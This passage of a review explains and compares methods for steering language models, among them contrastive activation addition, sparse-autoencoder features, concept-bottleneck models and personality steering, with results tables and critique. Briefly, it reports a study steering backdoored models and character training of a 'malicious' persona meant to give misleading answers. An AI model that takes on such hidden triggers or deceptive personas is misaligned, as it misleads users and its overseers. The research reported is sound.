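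They tested four ways of computing a vector on six models, and some failed even before being stress-tested. On questions about hallucination, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the target answer 58% of the time without steering. CAA raised this to 84%, and inference-time intervention (ITI), another way of deriving a direction from activations, raised it to 88%. Two methods based on PCA lowered it to 28%. In the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, CAA did not change the rate of target answers. The PCA methods also tended to reduce performance on the general tests, while CAA often left the Llama models' performance almost unchanged.

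The table shows the benchmark's control score (APC) for CAA on the same behaviour.

| Model | No steering | CAA | CAA with a role prompt | CAA with a reworded template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

In both Llama models, the role prompt removed more than half of the gain. Some of that loss may come from the role prompt itself, which could change the answers even without steering. Rewording the template did much less harm, and in two models the score rose slightly. Ding and colleagues describe steering methods as substantially brittle, which fits the results for role prompts better than those for rewording, at least for CAA on this behaviour.

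### What multiple-choice tests miss

The studies by Tan, Braun and Ding all relied on multiple-choice questions. These are quick to score because the model only has to produce one token, but they miss most of what can go wrong. The score compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers, so it would stay the same even if the vector made every later sentence unreadable. Damage also can't build up over a single token as it can in a written answer, where the software adds the vector to the activations of every new token and each token depends on the steered text before it.

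Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), which adjusts the steering strength for each token, in *In-Distribution Steering*. With MERA, Gemma 2 2B gave the target answer to every multiple-choice question about refusal. But when the model had to write full replies, MERA fixed almost none of the failures, and one reply broke down into repetitions of the word "Here". The two tests used different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

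*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 study by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They steered 16 models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on) and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

### From invented facts to repetition

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on a realistic writing task, summarising chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They applied difference-of-means vectors, each built from 100 pairs of texts, to change which topic a summary focused on, or its sentiment, toxicity or readability. They varied the steering strength from −5 to 5, usually with 250 source texts per setting.

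Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability in all the models. Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength reached about 2, presumably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. The table shows results for the smallest Llama model on news articles, with the reported spread after each "±".

| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
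|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 ± 0.5 | 0.27 ± 0.4 | 0.20 ± 0.5 | 0.79 ± 0.1 |
| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.00 ± 2.7 | 5.00 ± 2.1 | 4.94 ± 2.8 | 5.40 ± 5.7 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the spread in sentiment was more than twice the average, so many summaries probably stayed negative. At strength 2, nearly all were positive. But raising the strength from 1 to 2 also made the summaries less simple on average and doubled the spread in readability. Stronger steering can therefore make one property more consistent from text to text and another less consistent.

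The text deteriorated in two stages as the steering strength increased. First, the model invented facts that suited the target. It sometimes added happy events that weren't in the article when steered towards positive sentiment, and unpleasant details when steered towards negative sentiment. It invented less when steered for readability, perhaps because a model can simplify a sentence without changing the facts. At still higher strengths, the model repeated words associated with the target.

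For most properties, quality fell substantially once the strength went above 2 in either direction. When Llama 3 8B was steered for sentiment, its summaries stayed similar to the reference summaries at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Steering for toxicity reduced quality much more, with a sharp drop above a strength of 1, before the summaries had become noticeably toxic. By the time steering was strong enough to overcome the safety training, the output was often just a loop of toxic words. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that ruined the smaller models' text.

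The invented facts are more worrying than the repetition because they're harder to notice. A reader has to check the article to discover that the happy ending in a fluent summary was made up. The study's main quality measures were automatic, and they may have missed subtle inventions even at moderate steering strengths.

A prompt alone had almost no effect on quality. In small models it gave weaker control than steering, but in large ones it gave about the same control, so a developer with a large model has good reason to try a prompt first.

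Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The advantage shrank as the strength increased, and the combination also did more damage to text quality. In one of the Qwen models, combined steering towards a topic lowered quality more than steering alone did, especially above a strength of 1. The benefit comes from being able to use a lower strength, so a developer who adds a prompt without lowering the strength may end up with worse text.

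### Limiting the push

Another way to use less force is to add the steering vector only when the model isn't already doing what the developer wants. Braun and colleagues tested a simple version called conditional steering. At each token, the software checks how far the activation lies along the line through the two training averages, and adds nothing if it is already past the average for the target behaviour. In the flattery example, the honest average is (1, 3), so the software would add nothing to an activation of (0, 4). Conditional steering reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control.

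In-Distribution Steering (IDS) goes further and calculates a separate strength for every token at every steered layer:

1. Collect prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and prompts on which it doesn't. Record the activations at the last token and compute the difference-of-means vector at each layer.
2. Use PCA to compress the activations to a few dimensions, and measure how the target group is spread out in them.
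3. Set a limit that 95% of the target group's activations fall within. Distances are counted relative to the group's normal spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), so a step of a given size counts for more where the group varies little.
4. For each new token, apply the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within the limit. If no strength can do that, use the one that gets closest.
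5. Skip layers where the vector is poor at telling the two groups apart.

Suppose activations have only one dimension, the target group's average is 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is two standard deviations above the average, or 14. If the steering vector is 5 units long, a token at 4 gets a strength of 2, which moves it to 14. A token at 12 gets a strength of only 0.4. A token at 16 is outside the normal range, so it gets a strength of −0.4, which moves it back to 14. The method therefore moves activations to the edge of the normal range rather than to the average.

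Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with MERA and with plain CAA at two strengths on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their main score is the net share of failures that steering corrects. If steering makes things worse overall, the score is negative and gives the net share of good answers that it spoils. If 60 of 100 answers are good to begin with, fixing 20 bad ones gives a score of 0.5, and so does fixing 30 while spoiling 10. The score therefore can't show whether IDS reduces the number of reversed effects.

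GPT-4.1 judged whether each written answer showed the target behaviour. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | Hallucination | Immediate rewards | Refusal | Perplexity, all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 7.7 |
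| CAA, strength 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 4.6 |

IDS was the only method that did reasonably well on all three behaviours, and it did not collapse on refusal as MERA did. The comparison may put MERA at a disadvantage, because the researchers set its threshold using a dataset of spam text messages. IDS also had the best average rank on the single-token tests, although MERA and CAA at strength 1.5 ranked above it on refusal.

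The advantage of IDS over plain vectors is less certain. On written refusals, CAA at strength 1 did almost as well as IDS on average, beat it on three of the six models and produced more predictable text. CAA scored very low on the other two behaviours, but it may have been too weak there. In Gemma 2 2B, the average push from IDS across all layers and tokens was 1.5 to 4 times as strong as CAA's at strength 1. A fairer test would tune CAA's strength separately for each behaviour, as Robertson and colleagues recommend, then measure how much IDS still gains by adjusting the strength for every token.

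## Can a model be steered by naming a concept?

Most of the steering vectors described so far needed example texts and fresh tuning for each target. It would be easier to type a name, such as "baseball" or "flattery", and have software find the right intervention. Prompting already requires only the name, as in "mention baseball in every answer", so a method that changes activations has to offer some advantage over prompting.

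To turn a concept's name into a direction, a developer can either have a language model write examples of the concept and learn a direction from them, or look the concept up in a dictionary of directions that someone has already extracted and labelled.

### Learning the concept from examples

Concept activation vectors take the first route. Researchers originally used them to explain the decisions of image classifiers, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, turned them into a way of steering language models:

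1. Write about 100 pairs of prompts that lead the model to produce text with and without the concept, such as insulting and polite comments.
2. Record the activations at each layer, and train a linear probe (here a logistic regression classifier) on the two groups.
3. Scale the probe's direction to length 1. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each new prompt, add or subtract just enough of the vector to bring the classifier's probability to a chosen level.

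The last step supplies the distance that a probe's direction lacks. The classifier multiplies the activation by its weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the resulting score into a probability, so the required push is

*strength = (target score − current score) / length of w*

Suppose *w* is (3, 4), *b* is −16 and the current activation is (2, 3). The score is 6 + 12 − 16 = 2, which means an 88% probability of toxic text. To lower the probability to 12%, the score has to fall by 4, to −2. The length of *w* is 5, so the strength is −4/5 = −0.8. The steering vector is *w* divided by its length, or (0.6, 0.8), and the steered activation is (2, 3) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.52, 2.36). If the probability is already below 12%, the software leaves the activation unchanged.

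The method can also steer several concepts at once, such as making text more formal and less toxic. A push along one vector may change the classifier's score for another concept, so the software looks for the smallest total push that meets all the targets.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 most toxic prompts from a standard set. Llama 2 7B Chat's average toxicity score was 0.18 without steering, 0.19 with a prompt to avoid toxic text, and 0.16 with an ordinary vector of fixed strength. The better of their two versions lowered it to 0.09. On the base model, which lacks chat training, toxicity fell much less, from 0.41 to 0.35. In a second test, the chat model had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. It succeeded 56% of the time with steering and 53% of the time with a prompt.

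These are old models, and newer ones follow prompts much better. The method also sets the steering strength using the classifier's predictions. A predicted probability of 12% doesn't mean the model will write toxic text 12% of the time, because the classifier learned to recognise toxicity in the activations, not to predict the effect of changing them.

### Looking the concept up in a dictionary

The second route uses a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder converts an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct the activation:

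*feature values = cut-off(activation × encoder weights + encoder bias)*

*reconstruction = feature values × decoder weights + decoder bias*

The cut-off sets low values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for using features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), the penalty is a multiple of the sum of the feature values. Other versions base the penalty on the number of active features instead.

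The network learns its features without a predefined list of concepts. After training, a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label for it. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, publishes such labels for Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models.

A toy dictionary with three features shows the arithmetic. Let the activation (*x*, *y*) be (5, 3), and let the decoder bias be zero.

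| Feature | Encoder computes | Value | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | *y* | 3 | (1, 1) |
| Poetry | *x* − *y* − 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Law | *y* − *x* | −2, so 0 | (0, 1) |

The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (4, 3). It misses the true activation by (1, 0), which is the reconstruction error. To remove praise, the software does the following:

1. Save the error, (1, 0).
2. Set the value of "praise" to 0 and leave the other values alone.
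3. Decode the new values, which gives (1, 0).
4. Add the error back, which gives (2, 0), and pass this on to the next layer.

Researchers call this clamping. Without the last step, the model would lose whatever the dictionary fails to capture, even if the developer changed no feature at all. Restoring the error also simplifies the whole procedure to

*steered activation = activation + (chosen value − current value) × feature direction*

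In this example, that gives (5, 3) − 3 × (1, 1) = (2, 0), the same result. Clamping a feature is therefore activation steering with a ready-made vector and a strength that depends on the token. Some researchers skip the encoder and add a fixed multiple of the feature's direction.

### The AxBench results

Sparse autoencoders attracted a lot of interest as steering tools after demonstrations such as the one using a "sycophantic praise" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. AxBench (Wu et al., January 2025) was the first large test of whether sparse autoencoders steer models better than simpler methods.

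The researchers sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, so each concept in principle had its own feature. They tested two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the methods that learn from examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers containing each concept, and the model being steered wrote 72 ordinary answers. These examples cost less than one cent per concept. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept in its answers.

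Each method was tested on two tasks. In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths, and a judge model gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. In the detection test, each method scored passages for the presence of the concept. To make detection harder, some passages used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

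| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The sparse autoencoders' average steering score of 0.165 means that at least 83% of their answers scored 0 on at least one of the three questions. This is because an answer's overall score is 0 if it scores 0 on any question, and at least 1 otherwise.

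Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, because larger models follow instructions better. ReFT-r1, which trains a direction on example answers, nearly matched prompting on the 2B model at the earlier layer (0.633 against 0.698) but scored far below it on the 9B model.

Wu and colleagues steered with the autoencoders by adding the feature's direction. When they clamped the feature instead, the average fell to 0.088, although clamping did better on the larger model than on the smaller one.

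The linear probe, which is built almost exactly like a concept activation vector, ranked last for steering in this table. This seems to conflict with the toxicity results, but the tasks were different. Zhang and colleagues mostly removed one broad quality and adjusted the strength for each prompt. AxBench tests whether a method can insert hundreds of narrow topics into answers about something else, which is probably harder.

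### Detecting a concept and causing it

The table has two rows for sparse autoencoders because the researchers suspected that some labels were wrong, so they also used the training examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, nearly as good as the best methods, but didn't improve steering.

The toy dictionary shows how this can happen. Suppose its "praise" feature is active exactly when the model is about to flatter someone, and the later layers, as in the earlier poem example, use only *x* − *y* to choose between "wonderful" and "flawed". The feature's direction is (1, 1), which raises *x* and *y* equally, so clamping the feature to any value leaves the choice unchanged. The encoder determines how well a feature detects a concept, while steering depends on the decoder's direction and how the later layers use it.

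*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model write certain words. In Gemma 2, one feature at layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 hardly responded to words about hair, but amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

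The test for output features starts with a list of the 20 words that a feature's direction promotes most when multiplied directly by the model's output weights. The feature is then amplified while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". The feature's output score is high if one of the listed words becomes much more probable. The test takes one run of the model per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

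Features in the first half of the model were mostly input features, and those in the last third were mostly output features. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Most labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so they describe its input side and may be of little use for steering.

Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score on the 9B model from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with the scores AxBench reported. Their own unfiltered features scored much higher than AxBench's, so the filter accounts for only part of the difference.

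In a sample of features from all layers, a filter threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The higher average applies only to the concepts that remain, so the filter doesn't help a developer whose concept was removed.

The accuracy of a sparse autoencoder's feature descriptions is only weakly related to how well it steers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and scored each on AxBench steering and on how well a judge model could predict, from a feature's description, which texts would activate it. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, which means that the autoencoder with the more accurate descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs of autoencoders, compared with 50% expected by chance.

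They then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. These steered 52.5% better on average than features selected by the output score, though some of the gain may come from trying several subsets and keeping the best one for each autoencoder. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

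Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They argued that sparse autoencoders had done badly because of their labels, and replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had put on their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, covering subjects from cooking to law.

Their method treats every feature as a possible detector for every tag. For each post, it measures the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and predicts the tag if this share is above a threshold. A good match has high precision (the feature is rarely active in posts without the tag) and high recall (it is active in most posts with the tag). The researchers discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

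They then clamped these features in Gemma 2 9B, at layers 17 and 32, and ran the AxBench steering test. With tags from several of the sites, the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which scored around 0.6 on this model. Prompting with the same tags did better.

Some steered answers were quite good. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5 out of 2. With "dinosaur" turned up, it suggested dinosaur-themed names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. Others didn't address the question. With "China" turned up, the model described Beijing when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and the answer scored 0.

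The improvement over AxBench may come from tuning the strength for each feature, keeping only the best matches, or using better labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen present the first difference as important. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each. This is incorrect, because AxBench also selected the best factor "independently for every concept", then multiplied it by the feature's maximum activation. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, with 20 instructions instead of 10 and repeated splits between tuning and testing. But this can't explain much of the gain, because their results were close to AxBench's when they tested 100 random features using each feature's Neuronpedia label.

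Keeping the best matches clearly helped. In one comparison, the selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels restored. Both groups then had the same kind of label, so the advantage came from the selection. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the advantage came from the rest of the selection, which is based on detection. This is a little surprising after the AxBench result. One explanation is that the selection picks the strongest matches from thousands of features and many tags, while AxBench needed a feature for each concept on a fixed list.

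The new labels probably helped too, because some described the features' effects more accurately and because they were easier to write about. On the concept question alone, the selected features did nearly as well as prompting, whereas features with Neuronpedia labels had been far behind. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the Neuronpedia ones, and more accurate labels can't explain that improvement because prompting doesn't use the features. "Baseball", for example, is an easier subject than "error messages related to system calls and file operations", one of the Neuronpedia labels that Wu and colleagues used.

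The reply therefore shows that some features in a sparse autoencoder steer well and have accurate names. AxBench tested how well the method works for a concept somebody else has chosen, and the reply doesn't overturn that result. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of autoencoders and couldn't steer it well. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it more useful for research than for products. Steering successfully with a feature is good evidence that its label is right, because steering tests what the feature does.

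### Why a label can mislead

Even good labels help only with concepts that the dictionary contains. An autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct activations, which favours common topics, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that the resulting list is not guaranteed to be complete. A concept might have no feature, or it might be split across several.

Machine-written labels also tend to be shallow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the poor results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from descriptions of features instead of explicit definitions of behaviour. Results on word-level topics can't establish whether the same method could make a model more tactful.

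Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, show how much of an autoencoder's dictionary of features may be unusable. They started with 65,536 features from an autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B and removed those that were too rare, too common, or that a language model judged to be of poor quality. This left 16,261, about a quarter. Many of the rejected features had no clear meaning or mixed several unrelated ones. The remaining features were still repetitive, so the researchers merged near-synonyms and grouped related features, which produced a final list of 844 units covering 7,208 features.

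A third problem is that related concepts overlap inside the model. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) steered AxBench concepts by changing limited sets of neurons, and found that related concepts tended to use overlapping sets. Strengthening one concept may therefore bring related ones into the output. In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, the "cavalry" feature made the model write about a hungry horse, and "equipment" made it recommend shoes.

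The judge may add to the confusion. It gave the horse answer 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 when the "ornithology" feature produced a biography of Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird that grew up among finches, and when the "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish. Some of the failures in these benchmarks are near misses, although the difference may not matter to a developer who asked for cavalry and got a horse.

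Learning from examples avoids the labelling problem, but it works better for some concepts than others. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that simple linear methods easily found directions for anger and happiness but worked less well for more specific concepts, such as the fear of a particular object. Its own method takes into account that a prompt about a concept changes some activations a lot and others hardly at all, and it steered hundreds of concepts that earlier methods could not.

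### Building the names into the model

All these methods try to find concepts in a model that learned them without names. An alternative is to choose the list of concepts first and train the model to use it. A concept bottleneck model predicts which concepts are present in its input, then computes its output from those predictions. The original versions were image classifiers, and their short lists of concepts are too restrictive for general text.

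Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, adapted the idea to language in Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters built at the company Guide Labs. They first extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, and trained a labelling system to mark where these concepts appear in over a trillion tokens of text. Just before the output layer, the model then splits its hidden state into three parts:

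*hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder*

The first part is a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by the amount of its concept. The second has the same form, but the model learns these concepts on its own. The remainder is whatever the first two parts don't capture. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each concept's contribution to the raw score of every token can be calculated exactly. If the amount of "praise" is 0.5 and its direction gives "wonderful" a score of 4, the concept adds 2 to the raw score of "wonderful".

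To steer the model, the developer adds a concept's direction to the hidden states from a certain layer onwards. The direction is part of the model, so nobody has to estimate it. Concepts differ in how strongly they affect the output, so the software scales each direction to make its largest direct effect on any token the same for every concept.

Turning a concept down requires more care, because subtracting its direction lowers the scores of related words but raises those of words that point the other way. For a concept about academic publishing, this made the model favour "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore also correct the output scores directly, lowering only the scores of words that the concept promotes.

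Despite its design, the model wasn't easy to steer at first. The researchers tested it on 72 random concepts after the main training run. A judge model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it isn't comparable with AxBench's three-part scores.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
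| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but it considerably reduced the text's quality. For about a third of the concepts, no steering strength could activate the concept inside the model. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to training, in which the model learned to recognise concepts and use them in its predictions, but nobody inserted concepts from outside. Even a model with named concepts built into it can therefore detect a concept without being reliably steerable by it.

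The further training included four short phases in which the researchers inserted concepts and rewarded the model for activating them and writing words associated with them. In a smaller experiment, these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving quality, and hardly changed the results on general benchmarks.

Steering's final score of 1.148 is about the same as prompting's 1.156, but the prompting score comes from the earlier version of the model, and prompting may also have improved with further training. Combining averages also inflates the steering score, because good quality in one text can make up for a missing concept in another. When the researchers combined the two scores for each text before averaging, steering scored only 0.963.

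On general benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 48.2% for the older Llama 2 7B. Both Llama models took at least twice as much computation to train, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts. In the researchers' experiments at smaller scales, adding concepts lowered performance slightly, and the drop didn't grow with the size of the model.

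Castillo and colleagues' Mancelle-3B, released in November 2026, has a separate input for concepts instead of a bottleneck, and it keeps the usual input for text. During training, the concept input received a list showing which of the 844 units would appear in the next stretch of text and which wouldn't. The list helped the model predict the text, so the model learned to rely on it. After training, a user can steer the model by filling in the list.

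Castillo and colleagues tested Mancelle-3B on 100 AxBench concepts. It expressed them about as strongly as Qwen2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B when those models were prompted, but its answers were less fluent or less relevant. Qwen and SmolLM3 were trained on at least 20 times as much text, so the researchers also trained two models of about 400 million parameters on identical data, one with the concept input and one without. The model with the concept input could be steered much more strongly than the other could with any of the usual methods, or just as strongly with much better text.

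Their work also tests how well a developer can steer a model with only a concept's name. The AxBench concepts aren't on the list of 844 units, so the software has to translate each one into a combination of units. Matching the wording of the request to the wording of the units' labels produced combinations that had almost nothing in common with those computed from example texts (a cosine similarity of 0.03). Training a small correction on other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41. With this correction, a one-sentence description produced a concept score of roughly 1.2 out of 2 on the first 50 concepts, compared with 1.3 for combinations computed from examples.

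## Can a model's personality be changed or held steady?

A personality trait is a tendency that shows across many situations, so a single answer is weak evidence of one. A persona is the whole character a model presents, made up of many traits. Some developers want to give a model a new persona, and others want to stop it from losing the one it has.

Most research on traits uses the Big Five, which psychologists identified by analysing which descriptions of people tend to go together. Open people are curious and imaginative, conscientious people are orderly and reliable, extraverts are sociable and energetic, agreeable people are kind and trusting, and neurotic people are prone to anxiety. Questionnaires measure these traits with statements such as "I feel little concern for others" (a sign of low agreeableness), which people rate on a five-point scale. Researchers give language models the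 same questionnaires, though a model's ratings may poorly predict the rest of its behaviour.

### Three ways to set a personality

The quickest way to change a model's personality is to describe the desired one in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the description, such as "You are outgoing and love meeting new people", and a few-shot prompt adds examples of how such a person talks.

A developer can also train the model on examples of the character. AI companies do this to give their assistants traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but they haven't published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built an open version of the process and used it to train 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into three small models. It has three steps:

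1. **Constitution.** Write about ten first-person statements that describe the character. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. **Distillation.** Give these statements to a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, and have it answer a set of prompts in character. Have the model in training answer the same prompts without the statements. Then use DPO to make the teacher's answers more likely relative to the model's own.
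3. **Introspection.** Have the partly trained model write 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, then fine-tune it on these.

In the last step, the model fills in details that the ten statements leave out. For example, a Llama model with a nonchalant character wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

The third way is to add a trait direction to the activations. *Steering at the Source* follows a recipe known as persona vectors, which starts with five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for neutral behaviour. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 answers. The trait direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two groups of answers.

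*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) looks for directions in a model's activations that reflect how much of a trait is present. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every rating. The model strongly agreed that it felt little concern for others when answering as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, but disagreed when answering as the mobster Tony Soprano. The researchers then had the model answer ordinary questions in the style of each self-description, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

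These directions detected traits well, cleanly separating adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait, even though the regression had used none of them. They also steered the model reliably when it had to choose five of ten statements about itself. In open-ended writing, the effect was weak, and extra context in the prompt could easily override it. One reason may be that the researchers added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while most methods also steer every token of the answer.

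### Staying in character

Maiya and colleagues tested how well each method keeps a model in character when the model is told to stop. They took 500 prompts, added instructions such as to ignore any role-play, and used a classifier to predict which of the 11 characters each answer expressed. Characters set by a system prompt were the most fragile, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering vectors kept the character much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Character training worked best on average.

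In another test, the original model gave the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue from an answer that was out of character. The introspection step raised the classifier's score from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, where 1 means the classifier identified every character correctly.

A judge model also found the trained models' answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons. One answer from a Llama model steered to be sarcastic broke down into capital letters and very long hyphenated words. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher, so it may have preferred answers that resembled its own. The researchers also found the steering strength hard to tune, and the steered answers might have compared better with more tuning.

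The paper on character training reports that it has little or no effect on general abilities unless the character calls for such an effect. This is mostly right for the two benevolent characters tested, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 7 percentage points with either one. With the malicious character, Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 67% to 54%. That character's constitution asked for misleading answers, so the lower score may partly reflect successful training.

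### Prompts against vectors

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues introduced PsySET, a benchmark for steering emotions and Big Five traits. They tested prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors on four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

In one test of emotion, the models described their current feelings, recalled invented memories and interpreted ambiguous situations. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each text and graded its fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. In a separate test, the model chose its current emotion from a list. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

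| Method | Target emotion in open writing | Target emotion chosen from a list | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Few-shot prompt | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Strong vector in all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

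Text generated with the strong vector expressed the target emotion most often, but its fluency was far below the minimum of 4 that the researchers set for a usable method. Limiting the vector to two layers kept the text readable and had about as much effect as a simple prompt. Few-shot prompting gave the best balance between emotional expression and fluency.

Prompts controlled the intensity of an emotion less well than vectors did. The models expressed roughly the same amount of emotion whether the prompt asked for it "slightly" or "intensely", but increasing a vector's strength made the emotion steadily stronger.

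PsySET measures personality with a questionnaire, a set of everyday situations in which the model writes how it would respond, and a classifier that infers traits from writing style. For extraversion, the steering methods ranked differently on each measure. Fine-tuning did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the other two. Few-shot prompting produced the largest gap between models steered toward introversion and those steered toward extraversion, especially in writing style, but nearly every response to the situations scored an extreme 5 out of 5. A steering vector applied in a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situations and on writing style. Over all five traits together, prompting still did best.

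About six months later, two members of the team reached a different conclusion with better-tuned vectors. Blas, Jia and Ferrara suspected in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) that earlier studies had tried too few strengths. They collected 500 first-person statements that express a trait and 500 that express its opposite, and averaged the model's activations for each group. One unit of strength is half the distance between the two averages. They raised the strength one unit at a time until the text stopped being fluent. For openness in Gemma 3 12B, the best strength was 8 units, which a search limited to small values would have missed.

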